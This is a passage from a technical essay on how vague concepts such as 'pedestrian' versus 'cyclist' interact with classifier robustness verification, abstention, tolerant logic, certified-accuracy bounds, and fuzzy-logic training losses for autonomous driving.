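The vote achieves 92% instead of the promised 95% because it discards the labels of the 40% of annotators who called these people pedestrians. Drawing labels from the distribution of annotators' labels puts both words in the set.

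This answers the objection only where annotators disagree because the concept is vague, not because they made mistakes or the images were poor. Drawing labels at random also doesn't help if a labelling rule has made all the annotators agree.

A different kind of output could separate some of these cases. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) describes regions that contain, with a chosen probability, the whole label distribution of a picture. For the half-mounted cyclist in full view, such a region might run from 50% to 70% "cyclist". If annotators could see later frames without the van, the hidden woman's distribution would probably be near 0% or near 100%, so her region would have to include both ends. If the regions were narrow enough, the car could then distinguish disagreement over the word "cyclist" from a lack of evidence.

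Safety engineers can also reply that refusals need not match the borderline region. A car that takes extra care over a blurred pedestrian does no harm. The dangerous failure is a confident label that leads to the wrong action, and developers can test for that directly. They could photograph everyone in the row of 1,001 people with bicycles and require each output to be {pedestrian}, {cyclist} or {pedestrian, cyclist}. They can apply this test without deciding where pedestrians end and cyclists begin.

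## Local robustness and the sorites paradox

A classifier that sorts the row of 1,001 people into pedestrians and cyclists has to change its output somewhere, even if it abstains in between. Yet local robustness, a popular safety property for neural networks, requires the label to stay the same for all inputs close to a chosen one. Researchers introduced it because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to change the label.

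### Robustness as a tolerance principle

Let F(x) be the label that a classifier gives to input x, and let ‖x − v‖ be the distance between inputs x and v. The classifier is locally robust at v, for a distance ε, if

for every x: if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(v)

For pictures, the distance is often the largest change in any pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A distance of 2/255 allows every pixel to become lighter or darker by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

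The tolerance principle for "pedestrian" has a similar form: for every n, if person n is a pedestrian, so is person n + 1. In both cases a small change makes no difference. But local robustness concerns a classifier's output, not the meaning of a word, and it applies only around the chosen input v. Inputs near v must share its label, but the classifier need not be robust at those inputs, so the sorites argument stops after one step.

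Global robustness removes this protection by requiring the same thing at every input:

for every v and every x: if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(v)

If x is the share of a person's weight that rests on the bicycle, person n in the row has x = n/1,000. With ε = 0.001, global robustness implies F(0) = F(0.001), F(0.001) = F(0.002), and so on up to F(1). A globally robust classifier that labels person 0 a pedestrian must therefore give the same label to person 1,000, who is riding. For pictures, at a distance of 2/255, a chain of 128 steps can turn any picture into any other of the same size, because no pixel has to change by more than 255 brightness levels. A globally robust classifier would therefore give every picture of that size the same label, whether it shows a woman on foot or a litter bin.

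### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the general result. If a classifier takes real-valued inputs and uses at least two labels, it is not globally robust for any ε above 0. The proof follows a straight line between two inputs:

1. Choose an input v₁ with label a and an input v₂ with a different label b.
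2. Consider the points v₁ + δ(v₂ − v₁), where δ runs from 0 to 1.
3. The label must change somewhere along this line, since otherwise v₂ would have label a. So there is a point z with differently labelled points as close to it as one likes.
4. Whatever ε is, some inputs within ε of z have different labels, so the classifier is not locally robust at z.

This goes slightly further than the sorites, because the same point z is a counterexample for every ε, however small. Inputs that vary in fixed steps, such as pixel values in an image file, are an exception only if ε is smaller than one step. The only input within ε of v is then v itself, so the requirement holds trivially.

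Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the proof with a single-feature classifier. They trained it on five examples, all of which it labels correctly. It outputs 1 when 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 is at least 0, so the boundary is at 0.69459.

| Training example x | Label | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 0.69459 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.39459 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29459 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.00541 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.30541 |

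At 0.7 the classifier is robust only for distances below 0.00541. At 0.69459 it is not robust for any distance.

We can read x as the share of a person's weight on the bicycle, with 0 as "pedestrian" and 1 as "cyclist". The half-mounted cyclist, at x = 0.6, then gets the label "pedestrian", and the classifier is robust there for any distance below 0.0946. For person 700 it is robust only up to 0.0054. Both women are borderline cases, so a large safe distance shows only that the learned boundary is far away, not that the case is clear. If training had put the boundary at 0.55, halfway between the examples at 0.4 and 0.7, the classifier would be robust at both for distances below 0.15. The half-mounted cyclist would then be a "cyclist", with a safe distance of only 0.05. Better training can move the boundary away from the examples, but the classifier will still be fragile for cases near the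 boundary.

### Robustness at selected inputs

Developers can reply that they check robustness only at chosen test pictures or likely inputs, and never wanted it everywhere. VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that verify neural networks, draws its test inputs at random from existing datasets.

Izza and Marques-Silva answer that if developers knew in advance which inputs would occur, they would not need a learned classifier. If developers infer a probability distribution from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, they may infer the wrong one. Even the right distribution only makes other inputs unlikely, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

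This is a good objection to concluding from a sample of test pictures that a classifier is robust in general. But Izza and Marques-Silva go too far when they also claim that any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so". The one-feature classifier is robust at 0.7 for a distance of 0.005, and its failure at 0.69459 does not contradict that.

The developers' reply helps more for some pairs of classes than for others. The boundary between dogs and trucks can run through meaningless blends of pixels that no camera will ever record, but the boundary between pedestrians and cyclists has to run through realistic pictures, because real people can be anywhere between walking and riding. For example, the one-feature classifier's fragile point lies between persons 694 and 695, and a car could meet either of them.

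Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, restrict the requirement in a more principled way. They apply it only to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, measured as the gap between the highest class score and the next. Their tool searches for the lowest confidence above which no permitted change alters the label. In one test on a network that reads handwritten digits, the change was to black out a three-by-three-pixel square in the middle of the picture. Within three hours, the tool found the exact confidence above which this never turns a "2" into a "3". In the one-feature example, with a distance of 0.1 and the size of the score as the confidence, the lowest value is 0.932 × 0.1, or about 0.093. The result covers all inputs above the limit, including untested ones, but not those below it, where borderline cases may be.

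Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, restrict the robustness requirement to meaningful inputs. They describe each class with a probabilistic program, which uses random choices to generate new examples of the class, and estimate how often the network fails on those examples. Ideally, the examples lie well away from the true boundary between classes. That suits handwritten digits, but a program for "cyclist" that avoided the boundary would never generate a half-mounted cyclist. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen doubt that a formal description of the meaningful inputs exists in most cases.

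### A network with an extra label

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the requirement at every input and weaken what it says about labels. They give the network an extra label, ⊥, which means that it abstains. Two labels are compatible if they are the same or if at least one of them is ⊥. A network is globally robust in their sense if

for every x₁ and x₂: if ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, then F(x₁) and F(x₂) are compatible

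The network's output may therefore change from "pedestrian" to ⊥ or from ⊥ to "cyclist" within a distance of ε, but not from "pedestrian" to "cyclist". A band of abstention at least ε wide must separate the two labels.

To decide when to abstain, the network uses a Lipschitz constant for each class, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes that class's score by at most K × d. Suppose class j has the highest score, y_j. The score of ⊥ is the highest value that any rival i could reach if its own score rose, and the winner's score fell, by as much as possible:

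score of ⊥ = the largest value, over all classes i other than j, of y_i + (K_i + K_j) × r

Here r is the distance the network checks. For example, let "cyclist" score 2.0 and "pedestrian" 1.2, with K = 3 for both. If r is 0.1, ⊥ scores 1.2 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.8 and the network outputs "cyclist". If r is 0.2, ⊥ scores 2.4 and the network abstains. When the network outputs an ordinary label, no input within r can have a different highest-scoring ordinary label.

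Setting r to ε/2 is enough for global robustness. If two inputs with different ordinary labels were no more than ε apart, their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both and would need both labels, which is impossible.

The one-feature classifier has a single score with a Lipschitz constant of 0.932. For an ε of 0.1, r is 0.05, so the modified classifier abstains when the score is within 0.932 × 0.05 = 0.0466 of zero, which happens for inputs between about 0.645 and 0.745. This band contains the training example at 0.7, which the original classifier labelled correctly. Leino and colleagues discourage such losses by never counting ⊥ as correct during training, so the network learns to keep the band away from the examples. A network trained this way on handwritten digits gave the correct label, with a proof of robustness at a distance of 1.58, for 63% of test pictures. Distance here is the square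 root of the summed squared pixel changes, so 1.58 is enough to change all 784 pixels by about 0.056 each.

The hope is that the network will abstain only on inputs that don't resemble any real picture. This isn't possible for "pedestrian" and "cyclist", because any band between the two classes will include people a car might meet.

The sorites fails for such a network because compatibility is not transitive. "Pedestrian" and "cyclist" are each compatible with ⊥ but not with each other. Every pair of neighbours in the row gets compatible labels, although the labels at the two ends are incompatible.

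The price is two sharp edges in place of one:

| Person | x | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 644 | 0.644 | pedestrian |
| 645 | 0.645 | ⊥ |
| 744 | 0.744 | ⊥ |
| 745 | 0.745 | cyclist |

Whether these edges matter depends on what the car does when the network abstains. Suppose it must stop for pedestrians, may pass cyclists if it leaves them enough room, and stops when the network abstains. It will stop for person 744 and drive past person 745, although 70 grams separate the two women and the definition counts their labels as compatible. The edges' position depends on ε and the learned boundary, not on the losses assigned to errors, which Chow's rule uses to decide when to abstain.

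### Strict and tolerant truth

*Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, a 2012 paper by the philosophers Pablo Cobreros, Paul Egré, David Ripley and Robert van Rooij, presents a logic of vagueness with the same structure. The logic starts from a crisp extension for each predicate and a similarity relation that is reflexive (everyone is similar to herself) but need not be transitive. Someone is strictly a cyclist if everybody similar to her is in the extension of "cyclist", and tolerantly a cyclist if at least one person similar to her is.

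Suppose that "cyclist" begins at 0.69459, that everyone below is a pedestrian, and that two people are similar if their values of x differ by no more than 0.05. The one-feature network with the extra label then gives an ordinary label to exactly those people who strictly deserve it, apart from anybody exactly on an edge:

| x | Crisp extension | Strictly | Tolerantly | Network's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
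| 0.60 | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 0.68 | pedestrian | neither | both | ⊥ |
| 0.70 | cyclist | neither | both | ⊥ |
| 0.76 | cyclist | cyclist | cyclist | cyclist |

The match is looser in a large network. Its Lipschitz constants are upper bounds that usually overestimate how fast the scores can change, so the network also abstains on some strict cases.

The logic preserves the tolerance principle in this form: if someone is strictly a cyclist, anyone similar to her is at least tolerantly a cyclist. The person at 0.76 is strictly a cyclist, so the person at 0.72 is tolerantly one. The next step requires the person at 0.72 to be strictly a cyclist, but she isn't, because someone at 0.68 is similar to her and is a pedestrian. Each step is valid on its own, but the steps can't be chained, because a conclusion that holds only tolerantly cannot serve as a strict premise.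 Global robustness, as Leino and colleagues define it, has the same form, since a network that labels somebody a cyclist must not label anybody within ε a pedestrian.

This only works if similarity is not transitive. Rough set theory, a method for reasoning about data too coarse to tell some objects apart, has similar notions. *Rough concepts* (Conradie, Frittella and colleagues, 2020) explains that an object is "definitely" in a set if everything indistinguishable from it is in the set, and "possibly" in it if at least one such thing is. But in the standard theory indistinguishability is transitive. If neighbours in the row were indistinguishable in that sense, all 1,001 people would be indistinguishable from one another, so nobody would definitely be a cyclist and everybody possibly would be.

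This logic complicates verification. The person at 0.70 is tolerantly a cyclist and tolerantly not a cyclist. Tolerant truth alone behaves like the Logic of Paradox, and strict truth alone like strong Kleene logic, so "she is a pedestrian or a cyclist" is not strictly true of her. If a specification's rules apply only when their conditions are strictly true, the car would get no instruction to brake, and the writer has to add a rule for ⊥. Proof tools also routinely prove one result and use it as a premise for the next. In this logic, they would have to check that the first result holds strictly.

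### Pictures that people cannot tell apart

So far, similarity has meant a short distance between numbers, which need not match what people notice. Kamberov, in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025), shows two pictures of a cat that most people cannot tell apart, although a widely used classifier labels one a Persian and the other a tabby. He also shows an altered picture of a Labrador that the same classifier labels a Weimaraner, though the alteration is easy to see. He therefore replaces distance with indiscriminability. Two inputs are indiscriminable for a person at a given time if that person cannot then come to know that they are distinct. Kamberov calls such inputs Doppelgängers.

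Indiscriminability is often not transitive. Under Weber's law, people notice a difference in brightness or weight only if it exceeds a fixed proportion of the original. If that proportion is 2%, a series of 106 steps can lead from one lamp to another eight times as bright, although nobody can tell any lamp from the next. A classifier that calls the first lamp "dim" and the last "bright" must give different labels to two adjacent lamps that look the same.

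Kamberov proves this for any set of inputs that such chains connect. If the chains divide the inputs into several unconnected groups, a classifier can avoid the problem by giving each group a single label, which limits it to at most as many labels as there are groups. The row of cyclists presumably forms one group, because nobody can see a shift of 70 grams. Every classifier that uses both "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for this row therefore gives different labels to two people who look alike, however its developers train it.

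An extra label doesn't help by this standard. Kamberov warns that labelling unfamiliar inputs "NA" can create new pairs of indiscriminable inputs with different labels. He would count persons 644 and 645 as such a pair, since one is labelled "pedestrian" and the other ⊥. Leino and colleagues treat those labels as compatible. Kamberov's stricter view is right if the car acts differently on the two labels; otherwise the more lenient view is. His argument is mathematical. He takes the claim that human indiscriminability is not transitive from earlier research, and he does not measure where chains of indiscriminable images occur among photographs of road users.

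### How uncertain labels cap certified accuracy

Borderline cases also limit how well a robust classifier can score. The usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test pictures for which a tool can prove that the classifier gives the correct label to every input within ε of the picture. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive an upper bound on this share for any classifier.

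The Bayes error is the error rate that even the best possible classifier has when the same picture can carry different labels. A robustness requirement increases it by in effect extending each picture's label to everything within distance ε, including places where other pictures have a different label. On one artificial dataset, setting ε to 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On another, where the classes are more intricately mixed, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.

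For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun estimate that certified accuracy is capped at 67.49% at a distance of 2/255. The best certified result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, the last year in their comparison. If the estimate is right, better training methods could close only a small part of the remaining gap to 100%.

These figures come from a lenient test, which compares the classifier's answer at each neighbouring input with the correct label of the central picture. A stricter test also requires the answer to be correct for the neighbouring inputs themselves. Under that test, the certified accuracy of a network Zhang and Sun had trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 60.12% to 54.26%. On the first artificial dataset, where the two classes overlap, accuracy fell from 84.24% to almost zero.

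In the row of cyclists, persons 300 to 700 are borderline, so annotators label them differently and no single answer can match all the labels. These 401 people, 40% of the row, cannot count towards robust accuracy. With an ε of 0.1, the 100 people on each side of them cannot count either, because they have a borderline case within reach. That leaves 400 of the 1,001 people, so the stricter cap is 40%.

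The theorem is more certain than the figure of 67.49%, because the figure depends on Zhang and Sun's estimate of how the pictures of each class are distributed. This is difficult to estimate for images with thousands of pixel values. If someone certified a classifier at 70%, that would discredit the estimate but not the theorem. The uncertainty in the labels also does not have to come from vagueness. In Zhang and Sun's example, a photograph seems to show a cat but could show a dog from behind.

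### When the requirement is false of the concept

A robustness requirement can go wrong even without any uncertainty about labels. Li and colleagues distinguish three tests that often go under the same name. Suppose a specification stipulates that "cyclist" begins at person 600, and a classifier follows this rule perfectly. We check it at person 599 with an ε of 0.001, so her neighbours are persons 598 and 600:

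| What the test requires of every neighbour | Result for the perfect classifier |
|---|---|
| The label that is correct for the neighbour | pass |
| The label that is correct for person 599 | fail |
| The label that the classifier gives to person 599 | fail |

The classifier fails two of the tests because it classifies person 600 correctly, and it could pass them only by making a mistake. In this case the requirement is false of the concept itself, because the specification defines "cyclist" so that it applies to one of these women and not to the other.

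We can ask the same question about the vague word under each admissible sharpening. Let ε be 0.05, so that a person's neighbours are the 50 people on either side of her. Under every admissible sharpening, "cyclist" begins somewhere from person 300 to person 701, so the neighbours of persons 0 to 249 are all pedestrians and the neighbours of persons 751 to 1,000 are all cyclists. A specification can require the same label throughout the neighbourhood of any of these people, and a classifier that changes its label there has made an error. For person 600, the half-mounted cyclist, the requirement is wrong under sharpenings where "cyclist" begins anywhere from person 551 to person 650, and right under the others. If the requirement covers everyone in the row, it is superfalse (false under every sharpening), because each sharpening has a boundary somewhere.

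Salay and Czarnecki's invariants require the same label only after changes that leave the person unchanged, such as added snow. They still lead to the paradox if applied to everyone in the row. A difference of 70 grams may not alter a single pixel, so persons 599 and 600 can produce the same picture. If all the pictures of each person must get one label, these two must share it, as must 600 and 601, and so on to the end of the row. A developer can therefore impose this requirement only on selected people.

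A workable specification for the labels would require the classifier to give the correct label throughout the neighbourhood of each person from 0 to 249 and from 751 to 1,000. For persons 250 to 750, it would allow the classifier to abstain but forbid it to switch directly between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" within ε.

Some outputs should be robust along the whole row. Everyone in it is a pedestrian or a cyclist, so a car has to brake for any of them 15 m ahead, and a developer can require the output "brake" for all 1,001 people and all inputs close to theirs. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that the output must change somewhere, so the change will have to come outside the row, for example between a person crouching by the kerb and a sack of rubbish. A verifier who searches there will find inputs at which the classifier is not robust, and has to judge whether the car brakes for enough of them.

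## Fuzzy logic as a training loss for logical constraints

Developers can check a finished network for robustness or consistency, but they can also train it with a penalty for breaking a logical constraint, such as "no object is both a pedestrian and a cyclist". Training changes a network's weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss. A crisp constraint is either broken or satisfied, and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change which, so the constraint gives these steps no direction. Fuzzy logic adds values between broken and satisfied. Researchers call a logic that turns formulas into losses a differentiable logic.

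### From a constraint to a gradient

A developer can build the loss in four steps:

1. Replace each atom, such as "x is a pedestrian", by the network's output for that label.
2. Replace each connective by a fuzzy operator.
3. Subtract the resulting truth value from 1, so that full truth costs nothing.
4. Multiply the result by a weight and add it to the ordinary loss for wrong labels.

If the outputs for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are p and c, the constraint "not both" has a truth value of 1 minus the value of "p and c". The loss is 1 minus the constraint's truth value, so it equals the value of "p and c".

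Suppose a network gives the half-mounted cyclist 0.6 for "cyclist" and 0.4 for "pedestrian". For simplicity, suppose also that training changes these outputs directly. Each step lowers an output by 0.1 times the slope of the loss with respect to that output.

| Rule for "and" | Loss | Slope for "pedestrian" | Slope for "cyclist" | Outputs after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, min(p, c) | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 and 0.60 |
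| Product, p × c | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.34 and 0.56 |
| Łukasiewicz, max(0, p + c − 1) | 0 | none | none | 0.40 and 0.60 |

Under the product rule, the slope for each label is the other label's output, so the weaker label falls faster. With very small steps, c² − p² stays at 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2, so "cyclist" is at √0.2, or about 0.45, when "pedestrian" reaches 0. At a detection threshold of 0.5, the network would then assign her neither label, which satisfies "not both" but does not help a car that has to brake for her.

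Under Łukasiewicz's rule, 0.6 and 0.4 lie exactly at a kink, where there is no derivative, because they add up to 1. If the outputs add up to slightly more than 1, both slopes are 1, and if they add up to less, both are 0. The network learns nothing about her from this constraint, because the constraint is already fully satisfied under the rule. That result agreed with intuition when we evaluated "pedestrian and cyclist", but here it leaves the constraint with no training signal. A network whose class scores always add up to 1 would never learn anything from this version of the constraint.

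### Logic Tensor Networks and DL2

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) introduced one of the first general systems of this kind. The system represents each object as a list of numbers and each predicate as a function, learned from data, that returns a truth value from 0 to 1. Fuzzy connectives combine these values into truth values for formulas, and training searches for weights that make a set of formulas as true as possible.

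A constraint also has to cover many objects at once. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the system to records such as loan applications, gives the usual formula for "for every". If the n instances have truth values u₁ to uₙ, the value of the whole is

1 − (((1 − u₁)^r + … + (1 − uₙ)^r) ÷ n)^(1/r)

where r is at least 1 and sets how strict the quantifier is. Suppose three boxes satisfy "not both" to degrees 1, 1 and 0.76. The value of "no box is both" is 0.92 with r = 1, which is the plain average, 0.86 with r = 2 and 0.78 with r = 10. As r grows, the value approaches that of the worst box.

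Marc Fischer and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with DL2, a logic whose atoms are comparisons between numbers. In the original version, 0 means true and larger values mean larger violations:

- "a ≤ b" has the value max(a − b, 0).
- "φ and ψ" has the sum of the two values.
- "φ or ψ" has their product.

DL2 has no rule for "not", so the developer rewrites a negation as the opposite comparison. With a detection threshold of 0.5, "not both" becomes "p ≤ 0.5 or c ≤ 0.5". The loss is 0 × 0.1 = 0 for the half-mounted cyclist and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for outputs of 0.7 and 0.6. Like the robustness of a temporal formula, a DL2 value measures the distance from a sharp boundary that someone has already set. A loss of 0 means the crisp formula holds for that input.

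DL2 can also train for local robustness. According to *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023), the method searches the permitted neighbourhood of an image for the change that most violates the requirement, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there.

### Which operators learn well

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) is the most detailed study of fuzzy operators in training. It examines each operator's derivatives, because an operator with the right truth values may still give the model the wrong corrections.

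"For every" is the hardest part of a constraint to train on. If its truth value is the minimum over all instances, each training step corrects only the worst instance, which may be an exception to the rule. If it uses Łukasiewicz's "and", the slope is above 0 only when the average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n. Only 1/n! of all possible combinations of n truth values meet this condition, which is half for two instances but less than one in three million for ten. Van Krieken and colleagues recommend adding the logarithms of the truth values. The slope for an instance with value u is then 1/u, so the least true instances get the strongest correction. The usual cross-entropy loss has the same form.

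Conditionals are harder because there are two ways to repair a false one. Suppose the rule is "if something is crossing the road, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist", and a network gives a parked car 0.1 for "crossing" and 0 for "pedestrian or cyclist". The correct repair is to lower the score for "crossing".

| Rule for "if a then b" | Push up on "pedestrian or cyclist" | Push down on "crossing" |
|---|---|---|
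| Gödel | 1 | 0 |
| Product, b ÷ a | 10 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 1 |
| "Not a, or b" with the product's "or" | 0.1 | 1 |

Gödel's rule and the product's standard rule would both train the network to detect people in parked cars. The last rule, 1 − a + a × b, does better because how strongly it changes each part depends on the other's value. It can still go wrong when the network is unsure. In an example by van Krieken and colleagues, the constraint is "ravens are black" and an object gets 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black". Training could raise "black" to 1 because the object might be a raven, but also lower "raven" to about 0.3, so that the network no longer detects a raven.

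The imbalance comes from how common each case is. Most objects are neither ravens nor black, so when an object appears to break the rule, lowering the truth value of "raven" is usually right. Similarly, most objects in a street are not crossing it.

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the operators on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the pictures. The network could learn from the unlabeled pictures only through rules such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, they show the same digit". When trained without rules, it classified 95.2% (± 0.2 points) of test pictures correctly.

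| Connectives | Conditional as "not a, or b" | Standard fuzzy conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| Product | 96.5% | 94.8% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 94.9% |

Only the product operator, with "if a then b" read as "not a, or b", clearly beat the network trained without rules. About 92% of its total gradient went to the "if" parts of the rules, and 99% of that gradient was in the right direction. The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because most pictures do not show any given digit, so lowering the truth value of a randomly chosen "if" part would also usually be right.

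The best result, 98.0%, came from mixing operators from several families and using a larger set of rules. The usual logical laws no longer hold for such a mixture, so equivalent versions of a rule can train the network differently. Ladder networks, which use no logical rules, did better, reaching 98.9% with only 100 labelled pictures. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) also concludes that the best results require operators from different families.

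### Logical laws against useful slopes

Ślusarz and colleagues translated several differentiable logics into a common language and compared their properties. One of these logics, designed by Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas for Signal Temporal Logic, has a special "and" that takes any number of parts. The table lists some properties of the logic as a whole and of its "and".

| Property | DL2 | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product | Varnai and Dimarogonas |
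|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving any part improves the whole | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Repeating a part changes nothing | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Grouping does not matter | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "For every" distributes over "and" | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Whatever counts as fully true is provable | yes | yes | unproven | yes | no |

The property in the first row, which Varnai and Dimarogonas call shadow-lifting, matters for training. Gödel's logic has all the logical properties in the table but lacks shadow-lifting. Because it uses the minimum, the loss doesn't change when a network improves on everything except its worst failure.

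Varnai and Dimarogonas argued that no "and" can have the first three properties together. Ślusarz and colleagues found that the published proof fails in their framework and left the question open. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as proven. If the first property means that raising one part always raises the whole, a short argument supports the result. When grouping and repetition make no difference, "a and (a and b)" has the same value as "(a and a) and b", which is "a and b". If "a and b" and b had different values, joining a to the larger one would give a larger result, so "a and b" must equal b. The same reasoning with b repeated instead of a shows that "a and b" must also equal a, which is impossible when a and b differ.

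Affeldt and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to check properties of these logics, and corrected errors they found in earlier publications. They also proved that Varnai and Dimarogonas's "and" approaches the minimum as one of its parameters grows. Developers can therefore adjust this parameter to compromise between useful slopes and Gödel's laws, but the mathematics does not determine which value to use.

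Experiments have not settled the choice of logic either. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) compares various logics on tasks with few labels, and its results broadly agree with earlier ones. It also reports that the method adds a setting that is hard to tune and strongly affects how well each logic works. This is presumably the weight of the logical loss relative to the ordinary loss. If so, a comparison at a single weight may show only which logic suits that weight.

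### ROAD-R

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, tested the approach on street scenes. They used 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, in which every bounding box has some of 41 labels for who is there, what they are doing and where. They wrote 243 constraints, 214 of which rule out a pair of labels. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and a motorbike cannot be a bus (*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). Others link actions to agents; for example, anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the 243 constraints allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible sets of labels.

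The researchers kept only constraints that all the annotations satisfied. They dropped the constraint that nothing moves both towards the car and away from it, because some incorrect annotations violated it. They also left out rules of conduct such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real people break.

The experiments used six detectors, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 for deciding which labels count as present. More than 90% of predictions broke at least one constraint at every threshold, and 99% did at 0.9. At high thresholds, many violations probably come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. A detector that outputs no labels breaks exactly two constraints, which require an agent in every box and a location for every agent except a traffic light. But all six detectors also labelled some lights both red and green.

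Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies. They added a fuzzy loss during training, with each of the three families of connectives. They also corrected the detectors' outputs afterwards, using a solver to find the label changes with the lowest total penalty that satisfy every constraint. The table shows results for one of the six detectors. The score is average precision, averaged over the labels, for boxes that overlap the annotated ones by at least 0.5.

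| Treatment | Score | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.78 | at least 92% of predictions break one |
| Łukasiewicz loss | 31.78 | no significant improvement |
| Correction that changes the fewest labels | 30.56 | all satisfied |
| Correction weighted by each label's reliability | 30.78 | all satisfied |
| Łukasiewicz loss and weighted correction | 31.81 | all satisfied |

The fuzzy losses usually improved detection a little but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a constraint. Only the solver guaranteed that predictions satisfied the constraints, and it took about a millisecond at most. The scores are the best over several weights and thresholds, so a difference of 0.03 means little.

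Part of the reason may be that a constraint can be fully true in fuzzy logic but false once the scores are thresholded. If a detector gives each of the ten agent labels a score of 0.1, then under Łukasiewicz's rule "there is at least one agent" has the value min(1, 10 × 0.1) = 1, so it adds nothing to the loss. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports no agent.

The solver has a different weakness, because it makes labels consistent but not necessarily correct. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and all labels are equally reliable. A detector gives a woman crossing the road 0.52 for "car", 0.55 for "crossing" and 0.4 for "pedestrian", so it reports a car that is crossing, which breaks a constraint. The penalty for removing "crossing" is 0.55. The penalty for adding "pedestrian" is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and "car" would then have to be removed too. The solver therefore removes "crossing", and the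 vehicle's software receives a consistent but wrong report of a car that isn't crossing.

### Semantic loss

A loss can also use probabilities in place of degrees of truth. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced the best-known version. It treats every atom as crisp and every output as the probability that the atom is true, with the atoms independent of one another. The loss is

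−ln(probability that the constraint is true)

One constraint is that the half-mounted cyclist is exactly one of "pedestrian" and "cyclist". She is a cyclist and not a pedestrian with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36, and a pedestrian and not a cyclist with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16. The constraint is therefore true with probability 0.52, and the loss is −ln 0.52 ≈ 0.65.

The probability is the same however the developer writes the constraint, because equivalent formulas are true in exactly the same cases. Fuzzy connectives do not guarantee this:

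| "Exactly one", written as | Product connectives | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| (pedestrian or cyclist) and not (pedestrian and cyclist) | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| (pedestrian and not cyclist) or (cyclist and not pedestrian) | 0.46 | 0.52 |

*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) points out that the same constraint can be written in many equivalent ways. These can give different fuzzy losses, so two engineers who agree completely about a requirement could train different networks from it.

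Semantic loss can require a lot of computation, because in the worst case the number of combinations to consider doubles with each new atom. Compiling the formula into a more compact form often helps. The assumption of independence is also false for labels that exclude each other. For example, the calculation gives her a 24% chance of being both a pedestrian and a cyclist, which is impossible. Semantic loss nevertheless came close to the best results of its time in learning from mostly unlabelled pictures, using the constraint that every picture has exactly one label.

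### What the degrees mean in training

Although these losses use the operators of fuzzy logic, their values are not usually interpreted as degrees of membership. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes a formula's value as the system's "degree of confidence" that the formula is true. On that reading, a value of 0.6 for "cyclist" expresses uncertainty about whether the object is a cyclist, a question that has a definite answer.

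The losses treat intermediate values as errors. For the half-mounted cyclist, the semantic loss for "exactly one" pushes "cyclist" up to 1 and "pedestrian" down to 0. If 0.6 and 0.4 were her correct degrees of membership, they would need no correction. Researchers also choose operators by the slopes they produce rather than by how well they describe borderline cases. One such operator, a sum of logarithms, isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1. The degrees are a smooth substitute for a crisp constraint, so a developer can use them without taking a position on vagueness.

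The difference matters to a developer who wants the outputs to match the annotators' shares. Suppose 60% of annotators call her a cyclist and 40% a pedestrian, and the network has a separate output for each label. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the outputs are 0.6 and 0.4. If the developer adds the product loss for "not both" with equal weight, the minimum moves to about 0.53 and 0.29, so neither output matches the annotators' shares.

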